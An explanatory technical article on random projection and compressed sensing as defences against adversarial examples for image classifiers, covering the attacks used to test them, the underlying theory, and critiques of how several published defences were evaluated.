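# Random projection and compressed sensing as defences against adversarial examples, and how they are bypassed

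## What are these defences, and what are they meant to stop?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The classifier is usually a neural network that labels images, and the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. One family of defences compresses every image before it reaches the network, to try to remove the change while preserving the picture. Some of these defences use random projection, which multiplies the image by a random matrix with fewer rows than columns. Others use compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, to rebuild the image from fewer measurements than it has pixel values.

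### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and searched for a very small change to the pixels that would make it output a label they chose. AlexNet labelled a whole column of the altered photographs in the paper "ostrich".

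The standard illustration came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved every value in a photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the number scale used by the network GoogLeNet. The two versions look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

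Goodfellow and colleagues use a single weighted sum, the basic operation inside a network, to explain how small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose the sum has n inputs with weights w, and the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each move pushes the sum the same way, so it shifts by ε·n·a, where a is the average size of a weight. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so with ε = 0.007 the sum shifts by roughly a thousand times an average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so if the weights are all of similar size, they typically shift the sum by less than three times a weight.

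Experiments show the same gap between chosen and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that they were hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

### The budget

An attack needs a limit, since an attacker who may repaint the whole picture can simply hand over a picture of something else. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, write the human observer into the definition: the classifier's answer changes and a human annotator's does not. Nobody can compute the human half of that condition, so most papers replace it with a distance. Given an image x with true label y, an adversarial example is an image x′ = x + r such that

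f(x′) ≠ y and ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, r is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values must also stay in their valid range, usually 0 to 1. Three ways of measuring r are common.

- The **ℓ∞ norm** is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 of its 256 levels. Peck and Goossens (2024), in *Robust width*, test a defence on the photograph collection ImageNet at budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.
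- The **ℓ2 norm** is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker may spread it thinly or spend it in one place.
- The **ℓ0 norm** counts the changed values and ignores how far each one moved. (It is not strictly a norm, but everybody calls it one.) It suits physical tampering. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, give as instances the stickers that disguise a road sign, the printed spectacles that fool face recognition, and a patch that makes almost any image come out as "toaster".

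A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 and an ℓ0 size of 3,072. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 length of 1 and an ℓ0 size of 1, but the ℓ∞ size is about thirty times larger than in the first case. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the norm and the maximum size of the perturbation.

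Researchers usually score these defences by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The measured score is an upper bound on the system's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that the tested one missed.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges in its taxonomy of attacks that this is a very strong assumption, but explains that it tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the final label. NIST calls anything in between "gray-box", such as an attack where the attacker knows the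 architecture but not the weights.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target model. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples computed for one digit-recognition network also fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled the smaller one.

For defences that add a preprocessing step, it matters whether an attack is oblivious or adaptive. An oblivious attack is computed on the classifier as if the defence were not there. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses "adaptive" for an attack designed against the particular defence. An attacker can know every weight of the network and still mount an oblivious attack by ignoring the projection in front of it. Such an attack is in effect a transfer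 attack from the undefended classifier to the defended system.

### How an attack finds the perturbation

The main attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard test. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

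1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid range, then go back to step 2.

Each step is x_{t+1} = Proj(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))), where L is the loss and Proj is the clipping. The panda image came from a single step with no random start, which Goodfellow and colleagues call the fast gradient sign method.

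PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Both the finding and the conjecture assume that the gradient points in a useful direction, but a preprocessing step can spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. This effect is called gradient masking.

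Three related methods recur in the literature on these defences. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack of the same name that uses no gradients. It recolours randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that makes the classifier's scores worse. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks made up of two self-tuning versions of PGD, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack. The third method, adversarial training, is a defence that trains the network on adversarial examples generated afresh throughout training, so that its weights minimise the worst loss PGD can find within the budget.

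### Random projection

A random projection multiplies an image, written as a column x of n pixel values, by a random matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The entries of A are commonly drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Each of the m numbers in the result, Ax, is then a random weighted sum of all the pixel values.

It is not obvious that anything useful survives this. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, says that distances do. In words: a random projection nearly preserves the distance between every two points in a finite set, and the number of dimensions this takes depends on how many points there are and how much distortion is tolerable, but not on how many dimensions the points had at first. In the form that Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, gives, for N points and a distortion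 γ between 0 and 1, some map into m dimensions, with m of the order of γ⁻² log N, satisfies

(1 − γ)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Au − Av‖² ≤ (1 + γ)‖u − v‖²

for every two points u and v in the set. The lengths here are ℓ2 lengths.

The proof starts with one vector, chosen before the matrix is drawn. A suitably scaled random matrix A preserves that vector's squared length to within a factor of 1 ± γ, except with some small probability p, provided that m is of the order of γ⁻² log(1/p). The same bound applies to the difference between each pair of points. There are N(N − 1)/2 such differences, so if p = 1/N², the failure probabilities add up to less than one half, and a random draw works for every pair with probability greater than one half. The distribution of A does not depend on the data, so a defender can draw the matrix before the first image arrives.

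The lemma's constants matter at the size of real images. *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi, 2021) uses a version that requires m to exceed 8 log N / γ². For 10,000 images, the minimum is about 460 dimensions if squared distances must be accurate to within 40%. If they must be accurate to within 10%, it is about 7,400, more than the 3,072 values in a small colour image.

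### Compressed sensing

Preserved distances are enough for comparing images, but not for recovering them. Since A has fewer rows than columns, infinitely many inputs share the same Ax, so recovering the original from Ax requires a further assumption. Compressed sensing assumes that the input is sparse in some representation. A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. Photographs are rarely sparse as lists of pixels, but they are approximately sparse when written as sums of cosine waves or wavelets, because a few large coefficients account for most of the image. JPEG compression relies on this, as does the defence of Bafna and colleagues, who trained networks on images reduced to their largest cosine coefficients. The networks lost less than 1% of accuracy on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

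The compressed-sensing problem is to find a sparse x from

y = Ax + e,

where y holds the m measurements and e is an unknown error of length at most σ. (If the image is sparse in cosines or wavelets, x stands for its coefficients in that basis.) Searching for the sparsest x directly is hopeless at any realistic size. The usual substitute is ℓ1 recovery: among all vectors z with ‖Az − y‖₂ ≤ σ, take the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. When there is no error, this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely.

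A small example shows how recovery works and how it can fail. Let A be the single row (1, 2), and let the measurement be y = 2 with no error. The candidates are all pairs with x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. The pair with the smallest Euclidean length is (0.4, 0.8), which is not sparse. Minimising the ℓ1 norm instead gives the sparse pair (0, 1). But (2, 0) is just as sparse and gives the same measurement, because A maps the difference between the two pairs, (2, −1), to zero. If the true signal was (2, 0), recovery therefore returns the wrong answer.

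The restricted isometry property, or RIP, rules this out. A matrix has it at level k, with constant δ_k, if

(1 − δ_k)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖v‖²

for every k-sparse vector v. The difference between two k-sparse vectors is at most 2k-sparse, so a matrix with δ_2k below 1 cannot give both the same measurements. The inequality looks like the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma but covers different vectors: the lemma concerns a finite list of points, and the RIP concerns all sparse vectors, of which there are infinitely many. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, proved that under a somewhat stronger condition of this type, ℓ1 recovery returns every sufficiently sparse signal with an error at most proportional to σ. Random Gaussian matrices meet the condition with overwhelming probability as long as k is no more than a constant times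 m/log(n/m).

### From compression to defence

Natural images have structure. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, edges continue, and a few coefficients describe most of the scene. An adversarial perturbation is found by optimising over pixels and need not share this structure, so compression that suits images should keep the image and remove most of the perturbation. In Carbone and colleagues' geometric version of this argument, natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel grids, and adversarial perturbations mostly point away from it.

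Defenders have built two pipelines on this idea.

One type of defence multiplies the image x by a projection matrix A and classifies the result, Ax. The classifier takes m numbers instead of an image, so the defender has to train it on projected data. Carbone and colleagues draw several Gaussian matrices, train a separate network on the projections from each, and add up the class probabilities from all of these networks and the original one.

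One type of defence takes measurements y = Ax of the input image x, uses an algorithm (the recovery step) to rebuild an image x̂ from them, and passes x̂ to a classifier. Because x̂ is an image, an existing network can take it as input, and Peck and Goossens add their defence to networks without retraining them. Bafna and colleagues use a variant with no random matrix. They treat the whole tampered image as the measurement and split it into a part with few cosine coefficients, which they keep, and a part with few corrupted pixels, which they discard.

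In defences that use a matrix A, the attacker adds a perturbation r to the input x before A is applied. The system computes A(x + r) = Ax + Ar, so Ar takes the place of the error term e in compressed sensing. The attacker chooses this error, whereas in a scanner or camera it is whatever the sensor adds.

What the opponent can do about A depends on how the defender uses the randomness, and there are three cases.

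- With a **fixed and public** matrix, the defender draws A once and the attacker knows it. From the attacker's side A is then one more layer of the network.
- With a **fixed and secret** matrix, the defender draws A once and hides it, much like a cryptographic key. The attacker may know everything else, including the recipe that produced A.
- With a matrix **redrawn for every input**, there is no lasting secret to steal. The attacker may know the distribution of A but cannot know the draw that will meet a given image.

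Redrawing A is easy when the pipeline rebuilds the image, because the classifier always receives an image whatever A was. If the classifier works on Ax itself, the defender needs a stock of matrices and a separate network for each, because a network trained with one matrix does not work with another. Bafna and colleagues suggest also adding randomness outside A, by starting their recovery algorithm from a random point so that an attacker cannot predict exactly which image it will return, but they did not do this in their own experiments.

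## What does a random projection do to an adversarial perturbation?

A random matrix with a tenth as many rows as columns erases 90% of the directions in which an image can change. This does not help even the simplest classifier, a single weighted sum, resist an adversarial perturbation, though one might expect 90% of the perturbation to be erased too. For this classifier, all the relevant quantities have formulas.

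### The linear case

A linear classifier for 32 × 32 colour images computes the score wᵀx, the sum of the n = 3,072 values in image x weighted by w. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower a cat picture's score by at most ε‖w‖, by moving the picture directly against w.

The defender now draws a matrix A with m = 307 rows. Each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, but otherwise the rows point in random directions. They span the row space of A, the 307 directions that A keeps. A erases the remaining 2,765 directions, which form its null space. If the attacker chose the perturbation δ without knowing A, on average m/n of its squared length lies in the row space, because every orientation of the row space is equally likely.

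So A does remove about 90% of the perturbation's squared length, but it removes about 90% of the image's as well. Multiplying by √(n/m) restores the original scale. Write S = √(n/m)·A. Then

E‖Sδ‖² = ‖δ‖²,

where E is the average over random draws of A. For these values of n and m, a typical draw changes the squared length by about 8%.

Inner products survive too, because they are differences of squared lengths: 4⟨u, v⟩ = ‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖². *Dimensionality Reduction of Affine Variational Inequalities Using Random Projections* (2014) uses this step to extend the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma from distances to inner products. Suppose the defender replaces the weights w by Sw, so that the defended score is ⟨Sw, Sx⟩. A perturbation δ changes it by ⟨Sw, Sδ⟩, and

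E⟨Sw, Sδ⟩ = wᵀδ,

which is the change that δ caused without the defence. The defender relies on this identity to keep the scores of clean images right, and it applies equally to perturbations. An oblivious attack still lowers the score by ε‖w‖ on average, again give or take 8%.

An attacker who knows A can do better. The defended score equals (SᵀSw)ᵀx, so the system is a linear classifier with weights SᵀSw, and the best perturbation points against that vector. SᵀS is n/m times AᵀA, and AᵀA deletes the part of a vector that lies in the null space. What remains of w has a length of about √(m/n)‖w‖. The attack therefore moves the score by

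ε‖SᵀSw‖ ≈ (n/m)·√(m/n)·ε‖w‖ = √(n/m)·ε‖w‖,

or 3.16 times as much as without the projection. The extra factor comes from the rescaling. S multiplies lengths by √(n/m) to make up for what A removes, but A removes nothing from a vector that already lies in the row space. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not rule this out, because it covers only points fixed before the draw.

The projection also disturbs the scores of clean images. For a random matrix with independent entries, Ryder, Karnin and Liberty (2019), in *Asymmetric Random Projections*, bound the variance of ⟨Sw, Sx⟩ by

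(⟨w, x⟩² + ‖w‖²‖x‖²)/m.

Unless w and x point in nearly the same direction, the second term dominates, and the typical error is about ‖w‖‖x‖/√m. (With orthonormal rows it is smaller by a factor of √(1 − m/n), which is 5% here.)

Let ‖w‖ = 1 and ε = 1.7, which is roughly the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. An image with values of around 0.5 has a length of about 28. The oblivious attack moves the score by 1.7 and the informed attack moves it by 5.4, while the projection adds an error of about 1.5 to the score of a clean image.

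The error grows with ‖x‖, so a gap between two classes survives projection only if it is wide relative to the norm of the images. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, prove that a large enough m preserves this normalised margin. For 50,000 images and a normalised margin of 0.1, however, their bound requires more than 31,000 dimensions to guarantee a 99% chance that any margin remains, while each image has only 3,072.

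A defender can retrain the classifier instead of using the weights Sw, but the factor of 3.16 remains if the new classifier must give the same scores as the old one. Suppose that w is a weighted sum of training images, as it is when gradient descent starts from zero. A classifier that receives Ax is equivalent to applying some weight vector u in the row space to x. If u and w give every training image the same score, they also give w the same score, so uᵀw = ‖w‖². Only the part of w in the row space contributes to uᵀw, and that part is 3.16 times shorter than w, so u must be at least 3.16 times longer than w. The attacker's reach, ε‖u‖, therefore grows by at least the same factor.

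The damage can be far greater under an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ attack moves a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the original score depends on a single pixel value, that sum has only one nonzero term. After projection, the score depends a little on all 3,072 values, and the sum is about 130 times as large.

### Projecting only narrows the choice of classifiers

Part of this argument also holds for nonlinear classifiers such as deep networks. If a classifier g receives the projected image Ax, the whole system computes f(x) = g(Ax), which is itself a classifier of images. A classifier can be written this way exactly when it gives the same label to any two images whose difference lies in the null space of A. Such classifiers are a subset of all classifiers, so the best robust accuracy possible with a fixed projection cannot exceed the best possible without one.

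Any limit that holds for all classifiers therefore also holds for those that use a random projection. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives lower bounds on test error under attack for all classifiers. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) compute the lowest loss that any classifier could reach on several practical datasets when an attacker perturbs the test images.

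The argument does not rule out that projections could help during training. Bhagoji and colleagues also found that, at larger perturbation budgets, existing robust training methods fall short of the best possible loss. A restriction that excludes fragile classifiers could steer training towards a better one, much as a penalty on large weights does. But a random projection may not exclude the fragile ones, because the defender draws its null space without looking at the images.

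Redrawing the projection matrix A for every input turns the system into a random mixture of ordinary classifiers. An attacker can often still fool it by averaging gradients over many draws of A, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

### Why oblivious attacks weaken in experiments

In the linear example, an oblivious attack lost none of its effectiveness. In experiments with deep networks, it usually loses much of it, for ordinary reasons that have little to do with the projection erasing the perturbation.

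The linear defender kept the old weights and projected them, whereas Carbone and colleagues train new networks on the projected images. A new network has different gradients from the undefended one, but the oblivious attack is still computed from the old ones. Attacks weaken when transferred between any two networks, as in Szegedy and colleagues' transfer test, where neither network used a projection. A fair comparison would therefore include a network retrained without the projection, to show how much of the attack's effect is lost through retraining alone.

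Defences that rebuild the image, such as Peck and Goossens', can keep the existing network but change its input. A rebuilt image differs from the photographs the network was trained on, and a deep network's gradient varies with the input, so the direction that did most harm at the original image may do less at the rebuilt one. Some attacks also stop as soon as the label changes, so their examples lie just across the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance can push them back.

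An attacker who knows the defence can compute the gradient of the new network, or of the old network at the rebuilt image. How much the defence weakens an oblivious attack therefore doesn't show how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

Suppose the defender could do better than a random projection, with a filter that removed every part of the perturbation outside a random m-dimensional subspace but left the image and the network unchanged. How much would this weaken the attack?

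*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space with the shortest one in any direction. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the first is about √(n/m) times as long as the second, because the projection of w onto the subspace has length of about √(m/n)‖w‖. In the paper's worked example, the proven bounds on this ratio are within about 15% of √(n/m) once m reaches 250. If a projection kept 1% of the dimensions, the attacker would need a perturbation only ten times as long as without it.

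For a nonlinear classifier, the same law holds approximately if the boundary between two classes is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. If the perturbation can use only a tenth of the dimensions, their theorem applies only when this radius is at least about 50 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

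They did not estimate that radius for real networks, because it is hard to approximate in high dimensions. They tested the law itself on 1,000 images per network. The table gives their average ratios for LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 photographs, and for VGG-19, a much deeper network, on ImageNet.

| Share of dimensions open to the attacker | Predicted ratio, √(n/m) | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, ImageNet |
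|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.24 | 6.12 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.48 | 8.24 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.4 |

The subspace need not be fully random. Fawzi and colleagues built one from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, changed a network's label for the image to "Pineapple".

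Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extend the law to other norms. They ran PGD inside random subspaces against networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For an ℓp budget with p greater than 1, the success rate depended almost entirely on the single quantity

ε·(m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For ℓ2, this gives the same square root as before. For ℓ∞, q is 1, so an attacker limited to a tenth of the dimensions needs ten times the budget.

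A linear score shows why the norms differ. Suppose the attacker can change only a random tenth of the pixel values. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on those values, which is on average a tenth of the full sum. Under an ℓ2 budget, it moves the score by ε times the square root of the sum of their squared weights. That sum is also a tenth of its full value on average, so the attack retains about √0.1, or 32%, of its effect. The derivation fails for ℓ1 budgets, and the measured success rates also fit the formula less well.

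Godfrey and colleagues found that attack success rates fell sharply only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. They chose their subspaces at random and note that an attacker who can pick the subspace would probably do better.

So even the perfect filter would not stop an attacker with 3.16 times the ℓ2 budget. A real projection does worse, because it shrinks the image along with the perturbation. In the linear example, without rescaling, an informed attack's effect on the score shrinks by a factor of 3.16, but the clean score shrinks by a factor of 10 on average, so the attack becomes 3.16 times stronger relative to the score it has to overturn.

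The dimensions that matter are those the attacker can change, and projection does not reduce their number. Someone who supplies a full-size image still controls all 3,072 values, whatever the defender does with them afterwards. This answers a common argument for projection, that inputs with fewer dimensions are harder to attack. The premise itself has good evidence behind it. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), raising the resolution of one image collection from 64 to 400 cut the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a classifier about fifteenfold.

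### Projecting onto the data's own subspace

A defence's effect depends more on which directions it removes than on how many. Johnson and Rim (2026) demonstrate this on MNIST in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They use a network's weights and the pattern of active units on a given image to compute a small set of input directions to which the network is especially sensitive. Their attack succeeded 28.01% of the time. Deleting the sensitive directions from the perturbations cut this to 9.20%, but deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

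A defender could also choose directions from the data. Images in a dataset vary much more in some directions than in others, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 of these directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, and that 153 account for the same share in MNIST, whose images have 784.

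Their main result explains why networks are vulnerable in the remaining directions. It covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie exactly in a linear subspace. Gradient descent changes the weights of each hidden unit only by adding multiples of training images, so the part of the weights orthogonal to the data keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the output for images in the subspace, but it can change the output when a perturbation moves an image out of the subspace.

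Melamed and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is large. With high probability, its component orthogonal to the data has length at least √(ab/2), where a is the fraction of hidden units active on the image and b is the fraction of input directions orthogonal to the data. If there are enough orthogonal directions relative to the number of hidden units, moving along a single direction can flip the label of any image in the subspace, and only the distance required varies from image to image.

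Projecting onto the subspace that the images occupy would erase a perturbation orthogonal to it and leave the images unchanged. A random projection cannot do this. If the images occupy a 216-dimensional subspace and the defender projects them at random to 307 dimensions, the projected images still occupy a 216-dimensional subspace. A perturbation that was orthogonal to every image will now have, on average, 216/307, or 70%, of its squared length in that subspace. That part looks like a legitimate difference between two images, and no later filter can separate the two.

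The better projection discards some detail, because real images lie only approximately in a linear subspace. It also does nothing against perturbations within the subspace. Melamed and colleagues saw a similar limit when they shrank the starting weights of the first layer, which also shrinks the leftover part. On MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions by PCA, this made networks more robust to orthogonal perturbations and to unrestricted PGD, but barely changed their robustness to attacks within the subspace.

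Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute the explanation. They point out that if training fully converges, the leftover weights become negligible next to the trained ones, so the effect depends on stopping early and on large starting weights. They accept that the effect may matter in practice, since all training is finite.

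In their own model, each cluster of images has a small random offset outside the directions that carry the useful signal. The network learns weights for these offsets, which add only harmless constants on clean images but which an attacker can exploit. They prove that an attacker needs a smaller perturbation as the gap widens between the number of input values and the number of dimensions in which the data vary. They estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in between 9 and 32 dimensions, depending on the estimation method. In both accounts, the weakness lies in directions along which the images hardly vary, and a random projection mixes these with the directions along which they vary more.

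### Networks with random weights

A random projection followed by a network is a network with a random first layer. Theoretical studies of fully random networks have consistently found that random weights do not make adversarial examples rare.

A single random weighted sum gives a rough estimate of how small an adversarial perturbation can be. If the weights w are random and the image x has n entries, |wᵀx| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n, so x is about ‖x‖/√n from the boundary wᵀx = 0. For n = 3,072, this is 1.8% of the image's norm. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that random fully connected networks have adversarial examples at about this distance if each layer is narrower than the one before. Later work by Bubeck and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues, and Montanari and Wu relaxed and finally removed the condition on the widths.

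*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. One of its theorems requires only the first layer to be random. The later layers can be anything independent of the first, as long as every activation function σ is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z).

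1. Rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a different random first layer, so a fixed image with a random layer behaves like a random image with a fixed layer.
2. Because the network is odd, x and −x get opposite scores, so positive and negative scores each cover half of the possible inputs of a given length.
3. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any region that covers half of it. Almost every image is therefore close to one with the opposite label.

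The identity function is odd, so the theorem covers a purely linear random projection followed by a fixed network of this type. But the theorem's constants are loose. With n = 3,072 and a fully connected first layer, it guarantees an adversarial example with 95% probability only if the perturbation can reach about 20% of the image's length. For the image in the worked example, that is about 5.5, three times the budget used there.

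Daniely's 2025 proof also does not show how to find the adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, for typical inputs, one gradient step finds one at a distance of order ‖x‖/√n, where n is the total number of input values. The 2025 bound can be much weaker for convolutional networks, because in the worst case it shrinks only as the number of channels at each position grows. The newer proof assumes smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and layers that do not widen much. It also requires inputs with many channels, whereas a colour photograph has three.

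*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds how fast a random network's output can change anywhere in the input space. For wide networks without bias terms, the maximum rate grows like √n for ℓ2 perturbations and like n for ℓ∞ perturbations. A linear score with random weights has the same growth rates, and extra layers add only a slowly growing factor.

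These theorems do not cover a classifier trained on projected images. The proofs require the later layers to be independent of A, and training makes those layers depend on A, so the robustness of a trained defence has to be tested by attacking it.

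## Which defences use random projections, and what did they report?

Researchers have placed random projections in front of a classifier, inside it, and in its training loss. Several of these defences classified more than half of the test images correctly under attacks that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero. In most experiments, however, the attacker either ignored the projection or saw only one random draw of it.

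### Projections fixed before training

In *Training Robust Models Using Random Projection* (2016), Nguyen, Erfani and colleagues trained one network on several versions of the MNIST digits at once. One version is the original data. For each of the others, the defender draws a random matrix before training, keeps it, and multiplies every image by it. An extra input value marks which version an image comes from. At test time, the system projects the image with the same matrices and averages the network's outputs.

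The matrices are 784 × 784, so the projected images have as many values as the originals. A random square matrix is almost certainly invertible, so any protection must come from something other than a null space. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the projection makes the perturbation less effective by changing its direction.

They tested the defence with a transfer attack. They trained one network on half of the training set, moved each test image one step along that network's gradient, and gave the altered images to networks trained on the other half. The table shows the error rates when the norm of the step was 20% of the norm of the image.

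| Network | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| First network, attacked directly | 75.5% |
| Second network, no defence | 54.4% |
| Second network, trained with dropout (switching off random units) | 42.6% |
| Ten separate networks, one per projection | 50.7% |
| One network trained on 10 projections | 32.8% |
| One network trained on 20 projections | 30.4% |

Moving the attack to the undefended second network, which serves as the control, reduced its effect by 21 points. Training on 20 projections reduced it by another 24 points, more than dropout did. Projections also helped other kinds of classifier. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, misclassified 68.0% of the same images without projections and 17.0% with ten.

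Using ten separate networks, one per projection, barely improved on having no defence. RP-Ensemble, from Carbone and colleagues, also trains one network per projection, but its reported gains are much larger. On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.3 cut the undefended network's accuracy from 99.13% to 0.71%. An ensemble with 15 projections correctly classified 60.30% of the same altered images and 97.47% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, cut accuracy from 76.52% to zero. An ensemble with 12 projections raised accuracy under attack to 58.75%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 62.99%.

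Carbone and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended network, which is also a member of the ensemble. When they raised the number of projections on CIFAR-10 from 3 to 12, accuracy rose by about five points on attacked images and fell by about five on clean ones. Both changes would follow if the added networks outvoted the original, which is the only member the attack targeted and probably the most accurate on clean images.

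Their comparison with adversarial training is also weaker than it looks, because they trained the rival networks on a fixed set of adversarial examples from the undefended network instead of generating new ones during training. The network trained on PGD examples correctly classified 99.02% of the PGD test images but only 44.60% of those made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

RP-Regularizer, from the same paper, uses random projections only during training, to compute a penalty that is added to the loss. One version of the penalty projects each image down and back up, then measures the length of the loss gradient at the resulting image. The other projects the gradient itself and measures the squared length of the result, ‖R∇L‖², where R is a random matrix. Because random projection preserves squared length on average, the second version is in effect an ordinary penalty on large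 gradients, with some noise from the projection. On MNIST, the two versions scored between 36% and 52% on the transferred PGD images. On CIFAR-10, they scored 54% and 56% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but clean accuracy dropped from 76.52% to about 57%.

### A subspace built from the image itself

*GraCIAS* (Shukla, Turaga and Anand, 2020) cleans an image by projecting it onto blurred copies of itself. It needs no retraining and uses new random choices for every input.

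1. Blur the image with between 10 and 60 random filters, each covering 7 × 7 pixels.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the blurred copies, and keep enough of the leading directions to account for a randomly chosen 60% to 95% of the variance.
3. Project the original image onto those directions and pass the result to the existing network.

Blurring alone does not remove the perturbation. Any weighted sum of the copies equals the image blurred with some 7 × 7 filter, and there are only 49 independent filters of that size, so with 49 or more copies, one of the sums is the unblurred image, including its perturbation. In that case, only step 2 removes the perturbation, by discarding the minor directions.

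Shukla and colleagues also derive a bound to show that an image and its perturbed version produce similar subspaces. The bound divides by the smallest singular value of the set of copies, which they expect to be zero only in pathological cases. But 50 or more copies are always linearly dependent, so this value is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

They tested the defence on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the accuracy of Inception V3, one of their networks. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but uses a simple substitute when computing the gradient. Here the substitute is the identity function, which returns the image unchanged.

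| Attack | No defence | GraCIAS |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 22.88% | 37.63% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0% | 42.49% |
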